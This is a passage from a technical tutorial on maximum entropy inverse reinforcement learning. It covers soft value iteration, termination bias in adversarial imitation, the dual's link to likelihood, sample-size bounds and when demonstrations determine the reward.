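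Transport researchers know this problem well, because they use the same equations at γ = 1 to model route choice, under the name recursive logit. In a network with loops, there is no order in which to work backwards from the destination. As *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains, one can either iterate to a fixed point or solve a system of linear equations. With deterministic roads, the equations are linear in z(s) = exp(V(s)/α):

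z = Mz + b,

where the entry of M for a road is exp(r/α), and b is one at the destination and zero elsewhere. A finite solution with positive z exists if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Above 1, a linear solver may still return numbers, but they need not make sense. If the driver in the example can also leave for the destination from any point, by a road of weight w, the equation is z = 1.213z + w. Its solution is z = −4.69w, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

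Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted Recursive Path Choice Models*, prove that the recursive logit operator is a contraction under certain conditions on the parameters. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, describes the requirement as Σₐ exp(r(s, a)/α) being below 1 in every state. Equivalently, the expected immediate reward plus the bonus must be negative for every choice of action probabilities. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar condition for a broader class of bonuses, and proves that it rules out policies that cycle forever and gives a unique finite value.

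Even if the true weights satisfy such a condition, an algorithm fitting θ may try weights that do not. Oyama notes that researchers often avoid the problem by including only undesirable road features and adding a large penalty for U-turns, though this does not always work. He tests another remedy, a cap on the number of choices in a trip. The value of a place then depends on how many choices remain, so the algorithm can work backwards from the last one. With the cap, he could fit a model in which pedestrians like streets with greenery, whereas the uncapped model ran into numerical trouble. The cap also improved predictions by excluding routes with long detours or many loops. However, the modeller has to choose the cap, and it can affect the fitted weights.

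### Discounting the entropy

If a task has a discount, the entropy must have the same discount as the reward. If we discounted only the reward, a unit of reward at step t would count for γᵗ and a unit of entropy for α, so the agent would act as if its temperature were α/γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, this temperature would be about ten times its initial value after 22 steps. The agent would act more and more randomly, and the optimal policy would depend on the time step.

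### Overflow

Computing V directly from its formula can fail numerically. In standard double precision, exp(x) overflows when x is above about 709 and rounds to zero when x is below about −745. If two actions have values of −1,000 and −1,001, both exponentials become zero and the logarithm of their sum is minus infinity. Low temperatures make these failures more likely, since a value of 100 at α = 0.1 requires computing exp(1,000).

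The remedy is to subtract the largest action value, m, before taking exponentials:

V(s) = m + α log Σₐ exp((Q(s, a) − m)/α).

This is exact, because adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to V. The largest exponential is now 1, so the sum lies between 1 and |A|. For the two actions above, V = −1,000 + log(1 + exp(−1)) = −999.69. The backward pass of the 2008 algorithm computes Z directly, so Z can underflow on long trips unless the algorithm stores logarithms.

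### Absorbing states and termination bias

Most demonstrations end, but the infinite-horizon equations assume that the process never ends. The usual solution is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the task and never leaves. If this state has reward r₀ and a single action, its value is r₀/(1 − γ). The state should have only one action, because otherwise the agent would keep collecting an entropy bonus after finishing. With two actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus would add about 69 to the value of finishing.

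When the reward is unknown, r₀ is also unknown. Gleave and Toyer note that many implementations nevertheless implicitly set it to zero by treating each episode as a finite sequence that stops. The agent then compares the learned rewards for continuing with zero for ending. This leads to termination bias, in which the agent tries to prolong the episode if the learned rewards are all positive and to end it if they are all negative, regardless of what the demonstrator did.

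*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how it arises in adversarial imitation learning. Adversarial methods train a classifier to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the demonstrator, and reward the imitator for steps that look like the demonstrator's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

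In their example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible classifier gives D = ½ for the step from 1 to 2, D = ⅔ for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's path has a return of 1.78 and the path with the loop has a return of 2.44. The classifier correctly identifies the step back as one the demonstrator never takes, but the imitator still gains by taking it because it can then repeat the rewarded step from 1 to 2.

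Experiments show the same effect. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), in every environment, agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task and always continued until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents with rewards that could take either sign. But a reward that can take either sign is not always enough. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses such a reward, but that agents often learn to end episodes early because the reward is mostly negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the imitator.

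The bias can also make a poor algorithm look good. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Gleave and Toyer report that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. Freire and colleagues designed two tests to detect the bias. In both, an agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed preference for long or short episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

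Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning r₀ from the demonstrations along with the other rewards. They give the classifier an extra input that marks whether a state is absorbing, so it can learn whether the demonstrator tends to finish. They found that adding the absorbing state's value, γr₀/(1 − γ), directly to the last step's reward was much less stable in practice than learning that value through the Bellman recursion.

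The maintainers of imitation, a library of reward-learning algorithms, argue that tests on variable-length episodes remain unfair even with this correction, because the rule for ending an episode still reveals information about the reward. In common benchmarks such as balancing a pole on a cart, an algorithm only needs to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. They therefore recommend fixed-length episodes, and their library by default blocks training adversarial methods on variable-length ones.

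## Fitting the reward: feature matching as maximum likelihood

Soft value iteration gives the soft-optimal policy for any weights θ. To fit the reward, we find the weights at which this policy's feature expectation equals the demonstrator's. Minimising a function of θ gives these weights and also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated behaviour under the model.

### The dual function

For fixed θ, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian ℒ(π, θ) = H(A ‖ S) + θ·(μ(π) − μᴱ) is soft-optimal for the reward θ·φ, so the multipliers on the feature constraints act as reward weights. The largest possible sum of return and causal entropy is the expected soft value of the starting state, so the dual function is

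g(θ) = max_π ℒ(π, θ) = E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ.

The dual problem is to minimise g. If the demonstrator's average count of feature j rose slightly, the highest causal entropy consistent with the counts would change by −θⱼ times the increase, where θⱼ is the fitted weight. Ratios of weights give the rate at which the demonstrator trades one feature for another. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each road segment then had a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to the penalties for its length and type. The fixed penalty disfavoured routes made of many short roads.

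### The gradient and the likelihood

To differentiate g, differentiate the soft Bellman equations with respect to θ:

∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a), and ∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′).

The policy appears in the formula for ∇V because the derivative of log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) with respect to one action's value is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is π(a | s). These are the ordinary equations for evaluating a fixed policy, with features in place of rewards. So ∇V(s) is the expected discounted feature count from s onwards, and averaging over starting states gives

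∇g(θ) = μ(π) − μᴱ.

The gradient is the model's expected features minus the observed features, so it is zero exactly when the two match. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) get the opposite sign because they minimise negative entropy, which turns the dual into a maximisation.

The proof of the worst-case guarantee showed that the model's expected log loss on the demonstrator's actions is E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ, which is g(θ). This holds at every θ, not only at the fitted weights, so minimising g maximises the expected log likelihood of those actions. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so the weights that minimise g also maximise the expected log likelihood of whole trajectories.

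If the task has a discount, the log loss at step t has weight γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer call the corresponding quantity the discounted likelihood and note that it is not a normalised probability. Ordinary maximum likelihood weights every step equally, so it can give a different θ when the model does not describe the demonstrator exactly.

The log loss minus the demonstrator's causal entropy equals the KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the model's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses this identity to cover demonstrators that no choice of weights describes exactly. In that case, minimising the dual gives the soft-optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the demonstrator.

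### The learning loop

The gradient leads directly to an algorithm. Start with any weights and repeat three steps:

1. Run soft value iteration with the reward θ·φ to get the policy π.
2. Run a forward pass. Set D₀(s) = P(s₀ = s), then compute Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ,ₐ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). The model's feature expectation is μ(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) φ(s, a).
3. Replace θ by θ + η(μᴱ − μ(π)), where η is a step size.

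The loop stops when the two feature expectations are close enough. Unlike in the 2008 algorithm, the forward pass is exact even when outcomes are random, because the causal model is a policy acting in the real environment. The algorithm computes the demonstrator's feature expectations only once, but step 1 solves a new planning problem for every update, so it takes most of the computation. When there are too many states to list, later methods estimate μ(π) from sampled trajectories.

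The smallest example is a single choice between routes A and B. Suppose the demonstrator takes A on seven trips out of ten, and the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B. Then

g(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.7θ.

The model takes A with probability exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The gradient of the log likelihood per trip at θ = 0 is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 (the gradient of g is −0.2), so the update raises θ. With a step size of 4, the first three updates change θ to 0.800, 0.840 and 0.846. The solution is θ = log(7/3) = 0.847, where the model takes A with probability 0.7.

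If the demonstrator had taken A on all ten trips, g(θ) would be log(1 + exp(−θ)), which falls towards zero as θ grows but never reaches it. With the same step size, θ is about 8.3 after a thousand updates and 15.2 after a million. The policy hardly changes between these two values, since the probability of A is already 0.9998 at θ = 8.3. A program that stops when the features nearly match therefore returns a finite weight whose size depends mostly on when it stopped.

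### Convexity and luck

For any fixed policy π, ℒ(π, θ) is a linear function of θ plus a constant. The dual g(θ) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. Any local minimum of g is therefore global, even though the original problem is not convex in the action probabilities.

The Hessian of g, its matrix of second derivatives, measures how strongly the data constrain the weights. With deterministic transitions, it is the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. In the two-route example, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when outcomes are random, it includes only the variation that comes from the agent's choices, not from chance. If changing the weights in some direction leaves behaviour the same, g is flat in that direction and has many minimisers.

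The link to likelihood is less exact for a finite set of demonstrations. Adding up the log losses along one recorded trajectory τ, with γ = 1, gives

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₀) − θ·φ(τ) + Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − Σₛ′ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′)].

The last sum measures the demonstrator's luck by comparing the value of each state reached with the expected value of the states that could have followed. Its expectation is zero, but its average over a finite sample usually is not. It is a difference of two convex functions, so it need not be convex. If we replace each sampled V(sₜ₊₁) with its expected value, the sum disappears and the likelihood matches the dual. With deterministic transitions, the sum is always zero and the likelihood is convex.

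Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which convexity fails. An agent starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The agent then acts once more, earning θₓ for choosing a in x, θᵧ for choosing a in y, and nothing for choosing b. In the only demonstration, the agent chose b, happened to reach y, and then chose a. The table splits the demonstration's log loss into the dual and the luck term at two settings of the weights and at their midpoint.

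| (θₓ, θᵧ) | Log loss of the actions | Dual | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 | 0.946 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.643 | 0.275 | 1.368 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 | 1.054 |

The log loss is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The dual is lower at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity.

The two objectives also push θₓ in opposite directions. Minimising the dual pushes it towards minus infinity, because the demonstrator never chose a in x. Maximising the likelihood pushes it towards plus infinity, because a high value for x best explains why the agent gambled on b when a would certainly have led to y. The dual depends only on the features that the demonstrator collected, so it cannot distinguish reaching y by luck from reaching it by choice.

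With many demonstrations, chance variation averages out and the disagreement shrinks. Gleave and Toyer accept the equivalence as a reasonable approximation for large datasets. The 2010 paper states that gradient methods converge to the maximum likelihood weights. With sampled transitions, however, they converge to the minimum of the dual, which can differ from those weights. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest reducing the noise by fitting the model to the observed features, running the fitted policy in the MDP to improve the feature estimates, and fitting again. They note that the likelihood behind this procedure is not convex.

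### Neural network rewards

In many tasks, nobody knows the right features in advance, so researchers use a neural network r(s, a; θ) as the reward. The only change to the learning loop is that the gradient of the log likelihood becomes the demonstrator's average of Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) minus the model's average of the same quantity. With a linear reward, ∇r is the feature list φ, and the gradient reduces to the original rule.

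When the reward is a neural network, the maximum entropy justification for the policy's exponential form no longer applies, as Gleave and Toyer point out. That justification treats θ as multipliers on fixed feature constraints, and a network has no fixed features to match. The method still seems to work well in practice. Convexity is also lost, because the soft value is convex in the rewards but the rewards are no longer linear in θ.

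Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, recover a guarantee for very wide networks. They study rewards computed by a network with one hidden layer of m units, and prove that the objective for a fixed policy has the right curvature up to an error of order m^(−1/2). They then argue that, as m grows to infinity, any point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum. The argument relies on a sufficiently wide network behaving almost like a linear model near its random starting weights, so the result largely reduces to the linear case.

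They analyse two algorithms. The first runs an increasing number of steps of soft Q-learning, a sampling-based form of soft value iteration, before each reward update. After K updates, the average squared gradient is of order K^(−1/4), plus an error that shrinks with the network's width. The second takes one Q-learning step per reward update, and its rate is K^(−1/8). The first needs about K²/2 Q-learning steps for K updates, so the two rates are the same when measured in Q-learning steps. Both are slow, since halving the bound takes 256 times as many steps. The proofs also assume that the state distribution settles down quickly under every policy, and that the soft Bellman operator remains a contraction when a network approximates the values.

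In experiments with one demonstrated trajectory for each of four simulated robots, the single-step method reached 83% to 99.5% of the demonstrator's return. These experiments used two hidden layers of 64 units and a different algorithm for the policy, so they are evidence that the approach can work but do not test the theorem. The paper's bound on the number of demonstrations is less secure, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to weights fitted to the same data, while the inequality requires weights chosen before seeing the data.

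### Sampling error and regularisation

A learner never knows μᴱ exactly, only an average μ̂ over n demonstrations. Suppose every feature count lies between 0 and B. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expectation. Applying it to each of the k features shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the errors are at most

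ε = B √(log(2k/δ) / 2n).

The bound depends on the number of features only through a logarithm. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is 0.058B for 22 features and 0.075B for 2,200. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with margin-based and action-based methods, which they describe as scaling linearly with the number of features.

A tolerance on the constraints allows for these errors by requiring only that each |μⱼ(π) − μ̂ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ. This gives two constraints per feature, one on each side, with non-negative multipliers θⱼ⁺ and θⱼ⁻. Their difference is the reward weight θⱼ, and the tolerance adds εⱼ(θⱼ⁺ + θⱼ⁻) to the Lagrangian. At the minimum, at least one of the two multipliers is zero, so their sum is |θⱼ| and the dual becomes

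minimise E[V(s₀)] − θ·μ̂ + Σⱼ εⱼ|θⱼ|.

This penalty on the absolute size of the weights is called ℓ₁ regularisation. In 2006, Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire derived it from the tolerance in ordinary maximum entropy models, and both the 2008 and 2010 papers rely on their result. Features with larger sampling errors get larger penalties. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if the model can match that feature within its tolerance without using it. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which updates the weights by multiplying them instead of adding to them and has an effect similar to ℓ₁ regularisation.

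The penalty also keeps the weight θ from growing without bound. If the demonstrator takes route A ten times out of ten and the tolerance is 0.05, the model gives A probability 0.95, and θ is log 19, or about 2.94.

Hoeffding's inequality can give a very conservative tolerance. The table shows the fitted weight at δ = 0.05 for a demonstrator who takes A on 70% of trips.

| Trips | Tolerance | Model's probability of A | θ |
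|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.564 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.657 | 0.65 |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.7 | 0.847 |

Seven trips out of ten are consistent with a demonstrator who has no preference, so the weight is zero. Even with 1,000 trips, the penalty reduces the weight by almost a quarter. One can choose a smaller tolerance by testing how well the model predicts held-out demonstrations.

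### How many updates

For a smooth convex function that has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size gets within order 1/K of the minimum value after K updates. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) establishes convexity and smoothness for games with very many players. Its rewards are built from a kernel, so they can be non-linear in the state while remaining linear in the unknown coefficients. They are more flexible than rewards built from a short list of features, and they avoid the loss of convexity that a neural network brings.

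Alkır and colleagues prove a faster rate for such games without discounting, in which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every update. This requires strong convexity, meaning the curvature of the dual never falls below some positive number. In the two-route example with a step size of 4, the error shrinks by a factor of about six per update near the solution. If the demonstrator always takes A, the curvature falls towards zero as θ grows, and the error no longer shrinks by at least a constant factor at every update.

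These rates are measured in weight updates, each of which may require a full run of soft value iteration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse learners that improve the policy and the reward together in small steps. Over K rounds, the policy and the reward each accumulate a total shortfall relative to their best fixed choice in hindsight. If both shortfalls grow only as √K, the average of the K rewards has a gap of order K^(−1/2).

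### How many demonstrations

The same paper gives the strongest current result on sample size for linear rewards. Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the bound required four times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the excess KL divergence falls as 1/n, so halving it requires only twice as many. The squared error in the reward weights also falls as 1/n, if errors count for more in directions where the dual is more sharply curved.

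Their theorem applies to tasks with a fixed horizon, independent demonstrations, and bounded features and weights. It requires the dual to have positive curvature in every direction and n to exceed a threshold that rises as the curvature or the temperature falls. If the demonstrator is not soft-optimal, the theorem still holds, but it bounds how far the divergence exceeds that of the best available model. They also prove that when transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

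In that favourable case, classical large-sample theory gives an average excess KL divergence of about k/(2n) for k features and n demonstrations. With the taxi study's 22 features and roughly 1,850 training trips, that is about 0.006 per trip, far less than the difference of 1.06 in log probability between the trajectory model and the action-based model. If the formula is even roughly right for real drivers, missing features caused much more error than the limited number of trips. The formula grows linearly with k and falls as 1/n, whereas the Hoeffding bound grows only logarithmically with k but falls more slowly, as n^(−1/2), and depends on the total size of the weights. The Hoeffding bound is therefore more useful when there are many features and few demonstrations.

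Random outcomes make the problem harder because they add noise to the observed features. The constant in the 1/n rate then grows with the share of feature variation that comes from chance. The action likelihood depends on what the demonstrator chose in the states they reached, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximising it would avoid this increase. But that likelihood is not convex, and they leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run, even in small MDPs.

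Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first fit a policy directly to the actions by penalised maximum likelihood, then compute a reward that would produce it. Many rewards would, so they use least squares to select one. Their data are N steps of one continuous record instead of separate trips. Successive steps are correlated, so the effective sample size is N divided by the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point continues to affect the process.

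For a policy class with D parameters, their bound on the KL divergence is of order D/N, up to logarithms and the mixing time, plus the error of the best policy in the class. It assumes that the record mixes quickly from every starting state and that every policy in the class gives each action at least some minimum probability. For a neural network policy, the squared error in the reward is of order N^(−2β/(2β + d)), up to logarithms, where d is the dimension of the state and β is the number of derivatives that the soft Q-values have. A lower bound shows that no method can have a better exponent. With β = 2 and a 12-dimensional state, halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data. The bound also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which is a non-convex problem.

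## Which rewards a soft-optimal policy determines

A soft-optimal policy does not determine the reward behind it, even with unlimited demonstrations. The maximum entropy principle selects one distribution over behaviour, but many rewards can produce that distribution, and the principle provides no basis for choosing among them. Restricting the reward to combinations of a few features can hide this ambiguity, because few of the rewards that produce the distribution may have that form. With a flexible reward such as a neural network, the ambiguity is large.

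### The set of consistent rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Taking logarithms of π = exp((Q − V)/α) gives Q = α log π + V. The soft Bellman equations say that r is Q minus the discounted average of V over the next states, so

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

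Demonstrations reveal π but not V, and V turns out to be completely free. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. To check this, put V = v into the soft Bellman equations. Then Q = α log π + v, and

α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α) = v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s).

So v solves the equations, and for γ < 1 the contraction argument rules out any other solution.

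The formula leaves one free number, v(s), per state. A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square sum to one. The other 100 are the values v(s). The policy determines the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = α log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)), but not how much of that difference is immediate reward and how much comes from where the actions lead. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, some reward function fits exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

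Two rewards consistent with the same soft-optimal policy always differ by a term of the form c(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′), and adding such a term is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory, the discounted terms cancel in expectation except for the first, so shaping adds c(s₀) to the expected return of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping also preserves ordinary optimal policies, but other changes can preserve those too, such as lowering the reward of an action that an optimal agent never takes. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with some probability, so a change like that would alter its policy, and only shaping preserves it.

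Doubling a reward leaves an ordinary optimal policy unchanged, but at a fixed temperature it makes a soft-optimal policy less random. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore carry information about the size of the rewards relative to the temperature.

### The log of the policy as a reward

Setting v = 0 gives the simplest consistent reward, r(s, a) = α log π(a | s). The expected reward and the entropy bonus then cancel in every state, so every state has a soft value of zero. The agent therefore reproduces π by responding to immediate rewards alone.

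This is a problem for flexible reward models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the log-policy reward maximises the likelihood when nothing restricts the reward. A program could therefore measure how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, take the logarithms of those frequencies, and have a reward that fits as well as any other. It would copy the behaviour without using the transition probabilities or learning anything about the demonstrator's goals.

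The trajectory model in maximum entropy methods weights each action by everything that can follow it. Cao and colleagues are therefore mistaken to suggest that these methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this kind, whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(r). The log-policy reward shows only that far-sighted behaviour can always be explained as short-sighted behaviour under a different reward.

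The log-policy reward is enough for some purposes, such as comparing policies, which is how *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the difference in return between two policies is the same under every consistent reward. This holds only if the comparison uses the demonstrator's transition probabilities and discount factor.

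### A change of roads

A small example shows what goes wrong when the transitions change. At a junction, a driver can turn left along the river or right through an industrial estate. Both roads lead to work, where the trip ends with a value of zero. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Under reward A, the driver likes the river and is indifferent to everything else. Reward B is the log of the policy that reward A produces.

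| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | −0.341 |
| Turning right | 0 | −1.241 |
| Driving along the river | 1 | 0 |
| Driving through the estate | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of turning left | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| The same, after the roads swap | 0.289 | 0.711 |

Under reward A, turning left is worth 0.9 × 1 more than turning right. Under reward B it is worth −0.341 + 1.241 = 0.9 more, so the policies are identical and no number of trips could distinguish the two rewards. Suppose a new road layout swaps the routes, so that a left turn leads through the estate. An agent with reward A mostly turns right to reach the river, but an agent with reward B still mostly turns left, because reward B is assigned to the turn itself. Under reward A, the expected return is 0.26 for the agent with reward B and 0.64 for the agent that learned the right reward.

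This failure defeats the main purpose of learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour. It happens because the shaping term in r(s, a) contains an average over next states under the old transition probabilities, so it cancels only under those probabilities. If the term instead depended on the state actually reached, as c(s) − γc(s′), it would cancel under any transitions.

### Assumptions that make the reward unique

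One way to remove the ambiguity is to fix part of the reward in advance. Economists often assume that some reference action, such as doing nothing, has a known reward in every state. More generally, one can fix the average reward under a reference policy μ by requiring Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) for a known function g. Averaging the formula for consistent rewards over μ gives

v(s) = g(s) − α Σₐ μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ Σₐ,ₛ′ μ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

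This is the ordinary Bellman equation for evaluating the fixed policy μ. It has exactly one solution when γ < 1, so the reward is unique.

A unique reward can still be wrong. In the example, suppose we set the rewards for turning right and for driving along either road to zero. The only consistent reward then assigns 0.9 to turning left, which is false and fails after the swap as reward B does. To recover reward A, we would have to know in advance that the river is worth 1. Belomestny and colleagues instead choose the consistent reward with the smallest mean square over the demonstrator's own states and actions. Their convergence rates are for that reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

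When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two lists of weights give the same policy exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping term, c(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′) for some function c. The weights are therefore unique if no nonzero combination of the features has this form. When γ = 1, kilometres of progress towards work is a feature that does have this form, because it adds up to the same total on every trip from home to work.

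A third restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Reward B then drops out, because it distinguishes between two turns at the same junction. For a state-only reward, the formula must give the same r(s) whichever action we put into it, so for any two actions a and b,

α log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = γ Σₛ′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)) v(s′).

These equations determine v, and hence the reward, up to a constant if constant functions are the only ones whose expected next value never depends on the action. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. When transitions are deterministic, it holds exactly when chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if both are possible successors of the same state. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had given a similar condition in 2018 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but Cao and colleagues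 point out that it did not make the role of the actions precise and is insufficient on some readings.

In the example, the river road and the estate road are linked to each other, but neither is linked to the junction or to work. The policy therefore does not fully determine a state-only reward. For example, the junction's reward could be anything, because every trip starts there. But the river road's reward must be exactly 1 higher than the estate road's, and that difference is enough to predict the driver's turns after the swap. The equations can also have no solution, and then no state-only reward explains the policy.

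### Demonstrations from several environments

An alternative to restricting the reward is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. If the driver makes trips both before and after the swap, reward B doesn't fit the behavior, because it predicts 71% left turns in both periods. A change in patience also distinguishes the two rewards. With γ = 0.5 and the original roads, a driver with reward A turns left 62% of the time, while reward B still predicts 71%.

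Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different transition probabilities, P₁ and P₂, or different discounts, γ₁ and γ₂. Each policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown value function, and equating the two formulas gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The reward is unique up to a constant if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′) for all s and a

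forces w₁ or w₂ to be constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition in terms of shaping. Two environments fail to settle the reward when one potential in the first environment and another in the second change it in the same way.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces this condition with an equivalent one that a computer can check. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows per action, each containing that action's I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. If only the discount differs, the requirement reduces to the condition for state-only rewards, although the reward may now depend on the action. In 100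 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. In practice, the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can raise the rank and make the test pass when it should fail, so the paper also gives a version with a safety margin.

Adding more demonstrators cannot determine the reward if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. For example, a driver's choice of route doesn't change the weather, so adding a reward that depends only on the weather leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any such variable and note that such variables are common in economics. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, with productivity as the uncontrolled variable, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Restricting the reward to a combination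 of three known features, including sales and investment, made it unique.

Transfer to a new environment often doesn't require a unique reward, only that every reward consistent with the demonstrations gives the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this condition too. They tried the test on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind direction is a part of the state that the agent can't control. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, adding more did not narrow the set of consistent rewards any further. The reward was still ambiguous, but every reward in the set gave the right policy under a new wind pattern.

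A deadline can provide the variety with only one demonstrator. The last step has no future to consider, so choices there reveal differences in immediate reward. If the reward is the same at every step, earlier choices then reveal the value of reaching each state. Cao and colleagues extend a similar result by Kim and colleagues from deterministic to random transitions, assuming the reward for the final state is known. They require that every state can be reached from the start in the same number of steps, and that different action sequences produce sufficiently varied visit counts. If a task alternates between two groups of states, behaviour does not determine the reward, because raising every reward in one group by k and lowering every reward in the other by k/γ leaves behaviour unchanged.

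### Estimators built on these results

The formula for consistent rewards separates learning the policy from choosing a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this to avoid solving a new planning problem after every reward update. With α = 1, its method, GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
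2. Estimate Q^μ(s, a), the expected discounted total of log π − g for an agent that takes action a and then follows the reference policy μ. Repeated regression on observed transitions is enough.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q^μ(s, b) + g(s).

The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that requires a single reference action and learns an intermediate value only from the steps where the demonstrator took that action. With 200 trajectories in which the reference action was rare, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. GenPQR's advantage was largest when there were many actions. At 40 actions, its error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's rose above 4. The reference action's true reward was zero in all these simulations,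 so the simulations test the estimation but not the assumption that makes the reward unique. The error bound worsens as the demonstrator becomes closer to deterministic, because the logarithms of small probabilities are hard to estimate.

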